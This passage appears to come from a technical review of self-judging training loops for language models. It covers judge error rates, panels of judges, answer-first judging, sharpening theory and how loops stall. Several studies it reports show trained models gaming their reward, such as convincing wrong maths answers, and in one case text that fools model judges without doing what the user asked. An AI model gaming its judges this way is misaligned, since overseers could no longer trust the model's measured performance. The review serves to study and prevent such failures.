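The pass rate follows from these as it did for the judge that accepted 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones:

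$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am$$

The gap widens when the judge accepts wrong answers and narrows when it rejects correct ones. The table shows this calculation for the run in which the judge's scores changed least.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $a$ | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Miss rate, $m$ | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| False-positive rate, $f$ | 0.651 | 0.906 |
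| Accepted wrong answers, $(1-a)f$ | 0.515 | 0.723 |
| Rejected correct answers, $am$ | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.716 |

The gap after training averaged 0.735 across all three runs. About two-thirds of it existed before training, because the judge was already accepting most wrong answers. Training added the rest by raising the false-positive rate.

A judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so $f$ can't exceed 1 and the gap can't exceed $1-a$. No experiment could disprove this limit, although Zhou presents it as a testable prediction. It is still useful for estimating risk, because the judge could overstate the model's performance by up to 80 points when accuracy is 20%, but by at most five when accuracy is 95%.

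### Why the pass rate rose

The judge and the actor were the same model, so the judge could have become more lenient during training. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after training. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing. The ones it accepted from after training were shorter on average, so padding didn't explain the change. They were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

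Zhou also ran a control in which the exact-match check, instead of the judge, chose the preference pairs. The judge–truth gap changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points on the same kind of test while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. But even perfect labels raised accuracy by only three points, so these short runs gave the model little chance to improve at maths. We can't tell from them whether a longer run on a judge's verdicts would bring real gains along with the false ones.

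### Other judges accept the same mistakes

A developer might try to catch the problem by using a different judge. Zhou had four other models mark the answers, without any further training. This table and the previous one come from the same run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
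| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, even though the actor had trained only on its own verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have made this mistake least, but it also rejected a third of the correct answers.

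The last row shows a panel of three models from different developers, which accepts an answer only if all three do. It still accepted 55% of wrong answers, and the average over three runs was 65%. After training, all three accepted wrong answers on 255 problems where they had not all accepted the model's earlier answer. On 117 of those problems, none of the three had accepted it.

### Why a panel fails when its members share a signal

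Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the others, or 50% overall. The three judges unanimously accept 73% of the convincing ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and almost none of the others, which is about 36% of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, that figure would be only 12.5%. It is higher because the judges tend to accept the same answers. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the judges will unanimously accept 73% of them.

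Zhou states this in general form. Let $s$ measure how convincing a wrong answer is, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. If more convincing answers never have a lower chance of acceptance, then

$$\text{average of } q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s) \;\ge\; f_1\,f_2\,f_3$$

Here $f_i$ is judge $i$'s own false-positive rate. The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what it would be if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. A different voting rule doesn't solve the problem. In the example, a majority vote would accept 97% of the convincing wrong answers. Only a judge that relies on something other than how convincing an answer looks can reject them.

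If the judges' mistakes in Zhou's data had been unrelated, the rate would have been 24% before training and 47% after it. The observed rates were 44% and 55%, so the overlap between the judges mattered less after training than before. The larger problem was that training on one judge's verdicts had raised the false-positive rates of all three.

Using the panel as the reward didn't help either. The model's accuracy stayed the same, but it learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

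### Answering before judging

When Zhou told the judge to work out the answer independently and reject the candidate's answer if in doubt, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's reduced this rate to 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was in the prompt throughout. The test used 128 problems, and these percentages correspond to about 64 accepted wrong answers with the first instruction and one with the second. Llama-3.1-8B also improved greatly, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers.

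The MT-Bench researchers had used a similar idea when they gave GPT-4 its own separate solution as a reference. Zhou's analysis explains why it works. In the problem about the price of ten books, a judge that has already committed to the correct total of 280 dollars will reject an answer of 295. It can accept 295 only if it has made the same mistake itself, so if it reaches its answer independently,

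$$f \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so it would have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers if it had decided independently. It accepted 71.9%, so seeing the candidate's answer must have influenced it, whatever its instructions said.

Zhou then repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. That prevented a false improvement, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

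The method requires tasks whose answers a program can compare. It wouldn't work for a travel post about Hawaii, for example, because the judge's own post would never match the actor's. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer.

The judge must also be able to do the task. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each programming problem, then measured how far the judges' acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded those programs' pass rate on hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, this gap fell from 38 to 23 points. When a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did the same, its solutions were mostly wrong and the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

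Finally, the judge must not make the same mistakes as the actor. This was easy on GSM8K because the 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of problems as a judge but only 21% as an actor. The gap evidently arose because the model could write out its reasoning only as a judge. In an ordinary self-judging loop, the actor would reason too, so its remaining mistakes would be on problems the model finds hard, where the judge would be more likely to reach the same wrong answer.

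### How far the maths result extends

The gap was much smaller when the actor could reason or the questions were easier for it.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Highest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, varied maths problems with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
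| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Across the experiments that allowed reasoning on school maths, the gap was between 0.086 and 0.125. Few developers would switch off reasoning for maths, so the 0.735 gap shows what can happen but is a poor estimate of the usual result. The judge could still be poor when the gap was small. In the third row, it accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but only about one answer in six was wrong, so these mistakes had little effect on the total.

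A model that can reason can still overrate its own answers on problems it mostly gets wrong. Qwen3-1.7B could reason at length on the programming problems, but only about 30% of its programs passed the tests. Before any selection or training, the share of programs it judged correct was already 27.5 points higher than the share that passed. When it chose the best of 16 of its own programs, this gap grew to 59 points, yet only 29% of the chosen programs passed, compared with 27% for a single attempt. Developers often train models on problems near the limit of their ability, so this situation is common.

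The effect also varied between models and runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both actor and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect, probably because it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. Zhou trained only actors with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

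### A better judge on open-ended requests

For open-ended requests, researchers often use a stronger judge in place of a hidden answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. They then trained three actor models using the small judges' scores as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b score the actors' responses.

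Most models trained on judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned the full 9 points from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, both scores kept rising.

The researchers read the answers and found that the rise was misleading. An actor based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to produce text that didn't do what the user asked but still got a high score from the judge. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. Warning against such text in the judge's prompt didn't help. On the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard's second version, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the actor scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The other two actors scored much lower there, so not every model learns to do this.

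A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers poorly predicted the results of training with that judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88) than the 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (0.86). Yet only the actors trained with the reasoning judge scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, and at least one did so by deceiving it. A benchmark scored by a different company's model is therefore not an independent check if the same text can mislead both that model and the training judge.

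### When the list of criteria is the weak point

Dividing quality into criteria makes a judge's task more specific. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit.

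With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. A common error was crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. These results, unlike Zhou's, suggest that a better judge can prevent much of the damage.

But the lists themselves were incomplete. The three models compared medical answers from the actor trained with GPT-OSS-120B and from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the lists rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on the answer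 being correct or leaving something out. No human raters compared the two sets of answers, so it isn't certain that people would prefer the original model.

Some judges favour worse answers even before training begins. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from published computer science papers and had GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement. As judges, the same two models preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric written by a model, the replacement won every time. The researchers conclude that training on such verdicts would encourage "slop", though they assume the published sections are better and didn't check this with readers.

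They then had a program revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the human-written sections scored higher than the model's. On five papers kept out of this process, the human-written sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead. A rubric chosen this way might reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. The researchers told the program to avoid superficial clues, but five papers are too few to show that it did.

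### Human ratings after training

In a few projects, people rated a model after it had trained on a judge's scores for open-ended tasks. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined a judge's scores with rule-based checks. In a small blind test, the majority of raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the alternative in 8.7%. Four model judges preferred the trained model in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. The judges overstated how often the trained model won, but they agreed with the raters that it was better overall. The raters were not experts, so they could have missed the same errors as the judges.

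The best evidence comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They gave the judge, but not the model being trained, a list of requirements and a reference solution drawn from a published paper on the topic. A 750-word limit kept the plans from growing longer during training.

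Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. When all three experts assigned to a goal agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. Its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten. The improvement came from training on a model's judgments of its own plans, with help from information in the papers.

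The experts also found a weakness that the judge's scores had not shown. They rated the trained model's plans as more feasible in only 36% of comparisons, and clearer to carry out in 44%. During training, the model's own scores for keeping cost and effort low had risen, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, had fallen. The experts' ratings suggest that Claude's scores were more accurate. Claude had helped to choose the requirements on the judge's list, but its scores did not count towards the reward.

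After about 120 training steps, the overall scores began to diverge in the same way, as the model's own marks kept rising and Claude's no longer kept pace. Later plans also contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore chose the version from step 100 for the expert comparison. The experts didn't rate any later version, so Claude's marks are the only evidence of how much of the improvement would have lasted with further training.

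## What decides whether a self-judging loop keeps improving

Most self-judging loops, like the one Goel and colleagues ran, eventually stop improving, and information theory gives a reason to expect this. By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information that the data didn't contain, so a model that trains only on its own answers and judgments learns nothing new about the world. It is therefore surprising that such loops work at all.

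### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that the training makes a model's existing knowledge easier to reach. Models can often recognise good answers that they seldom write. Rating one answer is quick, but finding the highest-rated of all possible answers can be practically impossible. In what Huang and colleagues call sharpening, a loop samples some of the model's answers and trains the model on those it rates highly, so that it later produces similar answers at the first attempt.

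Their theory uses the simplest possible rating, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer. If training maximises this rating minus the usual penalty for drifting from the previous version, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 40% of the time and each of two others 30% of the time.

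| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 40% | 47% | 61% | 83% |
| Each of the others | 30% | 26% | 19% | 8% |

If the model's most likely answer is right, its accuracy on this question doubles in three rounds. If one of the other answers is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 8%, and the model assigns a higher probability to its wrong answer. Overall accuracy can't rise above the share of questions on which the model's highest-rated answer is correct, however long the loop runs.

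Huang and colleagues first tested the idea without training. They sampled 50 answers to each question and picked the one the model gave the highest probability. This method beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, for only some of them. It did badly when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, and when the answers picked were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

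They then trained two models on answers picked this way. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K, compared with greedy decoding before training. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, though with a large margin of error. These gains are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising without training and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

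Sharpening can also require many samples. If a model writes its top-rated answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight samples will rarely include it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples a method needs grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model writes its top-rated answer. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this limit.

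### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a judge could help before any training takes place. If $J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$, and $f_g$ stands for the answers that remain after judge $g$ has filtered them, the generation–verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In a self-judging loop, the same model writes the answers and judges them. Suppose it writes eight independent answers to each question, and each has a 40% chance of being correct. The program then picks one of the answers that the judge accepts.

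| Judge | Accepts, of right answers | Accepts, of wrong answers | Accuracy after selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40% | 0 points |
| Lenient | 96% | 65% | 50% | 10 points |
| Better | 90% | 30% | 67% | 27 points |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 98% | 58 points |

A perfect judge fails only when all eight answers are wrong, which happens 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). Out of every 100 answers, the judge in the third row accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the answers it accepts are right. The lenient judge has roughly the error rates that Zhou measured before training.

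Sampling 100 answers instead of eight would bring the perfect judge close to 100% but leave the better judge at 67%, because its yes-or-no verdicts can't distinguish right from wrong among the answers it accepts. The example assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model always answers the same 40% of questions correctly and fails on the rest, even a perfect judge can't raise that percentage.

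Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models without chat training. On maths problems, the smallest models gained almost no accuracy by using their own judgments to select answers, so they could not have improved by judging themselves. With the most reliable judging prompts, this selection removed a larger share of errors for larger models. On factual questions from Natural Questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the correct answer either. This fits the original Self-Rewarding run, in which scores on Natural Questions fell while the win rate doubled.

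Models can struggle to check answers even when checking is easy in theory. Verifying a completed four-by-four sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters got no useful gain from filtering their own answers to these puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers added 17 points.

When Song and colleagues ran a loop on GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first-round improvement in the smaller models came from learning the required answer format, which would have looked like better maths in a simple before-and-after comparison. These are 2024 models, so current ones may have larger gaps, but the same limit applies once a model's judging no longer adds anything to its answering.

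### What the theorems guarantee

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory to several rounds. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers and rates them by their log-probability, and a version of DPO trains it to match the differences between the ratings. The main theorem limits how often the final model is still unsure of its favourite answer:

$$U_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

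- $U_T$ is the share of prompts on which the model after $T$ rounds gives its own top answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$.
- $n$ is the number of pairs in each round.
- $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the probability of the starting model's top answer, so it is large for an unsure model.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its top answer on any prompt.
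- $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of a top answer over the runner-up.
- $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Only the second term in the brackets contains $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks with every round because $q$ is below one. With 10,000 pairs and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides this term by about 3.3, so it is 121 times smaller in round five than in round one. The researchers conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, whereas a single round may fail.

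The formula supports a weaker conclusion. The paper's definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the second term can't be larger than the first even in round one. Removing the second term would therefore at most halve the bound. An unsure starting model also makes $c$ small, and further rounds don't remove that effect from the first term.

The bound may be of little use for long answers. If a model's top answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. If we set $\gamma\delta$ to 1 and ignore the hidden constants, the bound then falls below 100% only when each round uses more than about 38,000 pairs, several times as many as Yuan and colleagues used.

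The theorem also concerns only the model's certainty, so the model in the 40–30–30 example satisfies it whether it settles on the right answer or a wrong one.

### From log-probability to written judgments

Self-Rewarding uses a different reward, a score that the model gives its own output in a written judgment. Huang and colleagues note that such scores fit their general definition of sharpening, but they did not test this kind of reward, and the multi-round theorem doesn't cover it.

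Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a reward based on log-probability tends to favour short answers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's written judgments favoured longer answers instead, and its answers more than doubled in length.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares a model's written judgments with the implicit reward it acquires through DPO, which measures how much more likely an answer has become relative to the reference model. When the researchers ran Self-Rewarding on Mistral-7B, the two signals ranked the answers differently in 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

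Some of the theory still applies to written judgments. Training can make an answer more common only if the model sometimes writes it, and the result depends on whether the answers the model rates highest are good. The proof that the model becomes steadily more certain doesn't apply, because it requires a reward that rises with the answer's probability. A judge's scores have no fixed link to probability, and they can change during training, as the meta-judge's preference for high scores did.

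A loop can also use the implicit reward directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started with two DPO-trained models. Each model wrote several answers to a prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards formed the next preference pair. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 8.0 points for the Mistral-based model and 9.4 for the Llama 3 model.

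The loop used no new labels, but its reward came from the preference data used in the earlier DPO stage, and Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed some of that data back in to keep the models from forgetting it. They also had to penalise length, because without a penalty the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With the penalty, they averaged 21 characters shorter.

### How loops stall

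A loop with written judgments also stalled in the Mistral experiments. The table gives AlpacaEval results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model than plain Mistral-7B.

| Self-Rewarding | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

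The ordinary win rate kept rising, but after round 1 the model was mostly writing longer answers. Plain Mistral-7B also peaked after one round, at 12.6%, and ended at 10.7%. Its judge was right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a usable verdict, which is close to chance. Self-Rewarding doesn't always stall this early. In the later runs with GPT-4o-graded judging examples, a Mistral 7B model doubled its length-controlled win rate.

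In the longest test, described in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on maths problems for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero rewards the majority answer instead of using written judgments, so when most answers agree on a wrong result, it rewards them and gives nothing to a correct one. At five points in training, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 500 new problems.

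| Round | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

In the R-Zero run, the number of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts fell by 99 between rounds 4 and 15. Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their GSM8K loop, where models became more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed within many. Sharpening would produce this pattern because it shifts probability from rare answers, including correct ones, to likely ones. In the R-Zero run, single-attempt accuracy also fell, so the model was getting worse even at problems it had often solved before.

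Rewarding confident mistakes would explain both declines. Song and colleagues similarly suggest that their models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. But neither team counted how often a popular wrong answer replaced a correct one, so this explanation is the most plausible but remains unconfirmed.

### Detecting updates that add nothing new

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a loop declines once its new training data contains nothing that the model could still learn. To detect this, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from round $t-1$, then measure how badly it predicts the text from round $t$. If $\bar\ell$ is the average prediction error per token and $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, the learnable information gain is

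$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

If the small model has learned the earlier data perfectly, this equals

$$C_t = \text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of texts in round $t$. The KL term measures how much the new texts differ from the old ones, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied a set of texts is. A value near zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed, or that the new texts are different but less varied. A high value doesn't guarantee useful data, since gibberish would be very hard to predict.

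In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping each run after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule and 47.2% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. The rule doesn't need an answer key.

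The researchers also used the score during training to give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on seven maths tests was 50.2% with neither change, 51.3% with the weighting alone, 52.5% with the stopping rule alone and 53.6% with both. Adding outside examples that resembled the model's mistakes raised the average further to 55.7%, a gain about as large as that from the stopping rule.

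### Making a model's rewards agree

The researchers who compared Mistral's two reward signals also tried to make them agree. Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), makes two changes to Self-Rewarding:

1. When one signal is confident about a pair (above 70%), training moves the other towards it.
2. DPO uses only pairs on which the signals agree at that moment.

SCIR also averaged the judge's verdicts over two prompts and both orders of the answers, and penalised length in later rounds. Three rounds of SCIR raised plain Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. Using Skywork's external reward model instead raised it from 10.2% to 15.9%. SCIR raised the Instruct model's win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, but only 0.2 points of that gain came in round 3.

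When two signals agree on a label, it can be more likely to be correct. If each signal is right on 60% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 36% of pairs and both wrong on 16%, so they agree on 52% of pairs, and 69% of those labels are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, only 60% of the labels they agree on are correct. Training the signals to agree could therefore make agreement less informative, by making their mistakes more alike. With the Instruct model, however, accuracy on the RewardBench pairs where its signals agreed rose from round to round.

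In the third round for plain Mistral-7B, the full SCIR method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. The researchers also ran that round with one part removed at a time. The win rate was 22.7% without the agreement training and 22.4% without the selection of pairs, so most of the gain remained when either part was missing. Scores on tests with answer keys hardly changed over the three rounds, and GSM8K went from 36.6% to 36.5%. SCIR seems to have made the model's answers more appealing to AlpacaEval's judge without improving its maths.

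CREAM instead adds a regularisation term that keeps the rewards implied by DPO more consistent from one round to the next. This reduces the influence of labels that depend on a preference found in only one version of the model. Neither method can correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Combining different ways of judging is a simpler remedy. Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed several checks by the same model, such as a score with reasons and the probability it gave to the word "Correct". For Qwen2-1.5B, those two checks had gaps of 2.8 and 5.3 points separately and 7.7 points together.

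### Fixed judges and trained judges

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that loops improve most when their reward comes from a formal check and least when a model assesses itself without help. Although the evidence is very recent and one person classified the papers, this conclusion suggests that giving a judge better information may matter more than training it.

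Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a fixed judge that has information the actor lacks. Their loop has three roles, all starting from the same model:

1. A Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task about it, such as a long question or a summary.
2. The Judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the same article and writes a list of criteria for a good answer.
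3. A Solver, which has not seen the article, searches for information and writes an answer.
4. The Judge checks the answer against the criteria, and reinforcement learning rewards the Solver for meeting them.

The Challenger also trains, and its reward is highest when the Solver meets about half of the criteria. The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, judged by GPT-5.4-mini. The last column gives scores for the same models trained on about 9,000 curated prompts.

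| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Some of the first-round gain came from learning to use the search tool. But the models also improved on short factual questions with known answers, by 7.8 to 13.8 points overall and by 3.7 to 7.3 points after round 1. Song and colleagues had found almost no gap on such questions. The results differ because SCOPE's Solver can look facts up, so new information enters the loop through the articles and search results.

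Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the Judge in one round of training. Varying the model that checked the answers from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points. Using the 4-billion-parameter model to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, because its criteria often left out the article's specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could pass.

The tasks had to keep changing for the Solver to keep improving substantially. When the researchers froze Qwen3-8B's Challenger after round 1, the Solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when both kept training. By round 3, the Solver met 71% of the criteria with the Challenger frozen, so the tasks had become too easy for it to learn much from them.

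Training also required a penalty on long answers and a check that tasks were about the article. Without the penalty, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 32.8 in round 3, well below its starting score. Without the check, it fell to 37.4. Both runs had looked normal through round 2, so a developer who stopped there would have missed the problem.

SCOPE is hard to compare directly with loops that train the judge, because the tasks and the number of rounds also differ.

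| Loop | Tasks | Judge | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Questions and writing based on articles | Frozen, reads the article | 3 | Still improving |
| SCIR | Everyday requests | Trained to agree with the implicit reward | 3 | Still improving, one model only slightly |
| Meta-Rewarding | Everyday requests | Trained on its own judgments for two rounds | 4 | Still improving |
| J-Zero | Self-written tasks | Trained on pairs with an assumed order | 10 | Still improving |

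Three rounds are too few to show that a frozen judge is enough. J-Zero with a frozen Judge also did well for three rounds before it levelled off, and SCOPE's gains were already shrinking, from 6.5 to 2.1 to 1.8 points per round for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.1 to 2.1 to 0.6 for OLMo-3-7B. Running SCOPE for ten rounds, once with a frozen Judge and once with a trained one, would show whether new articles are enough to keep the model improving or whether the Judge must eventually improve too.
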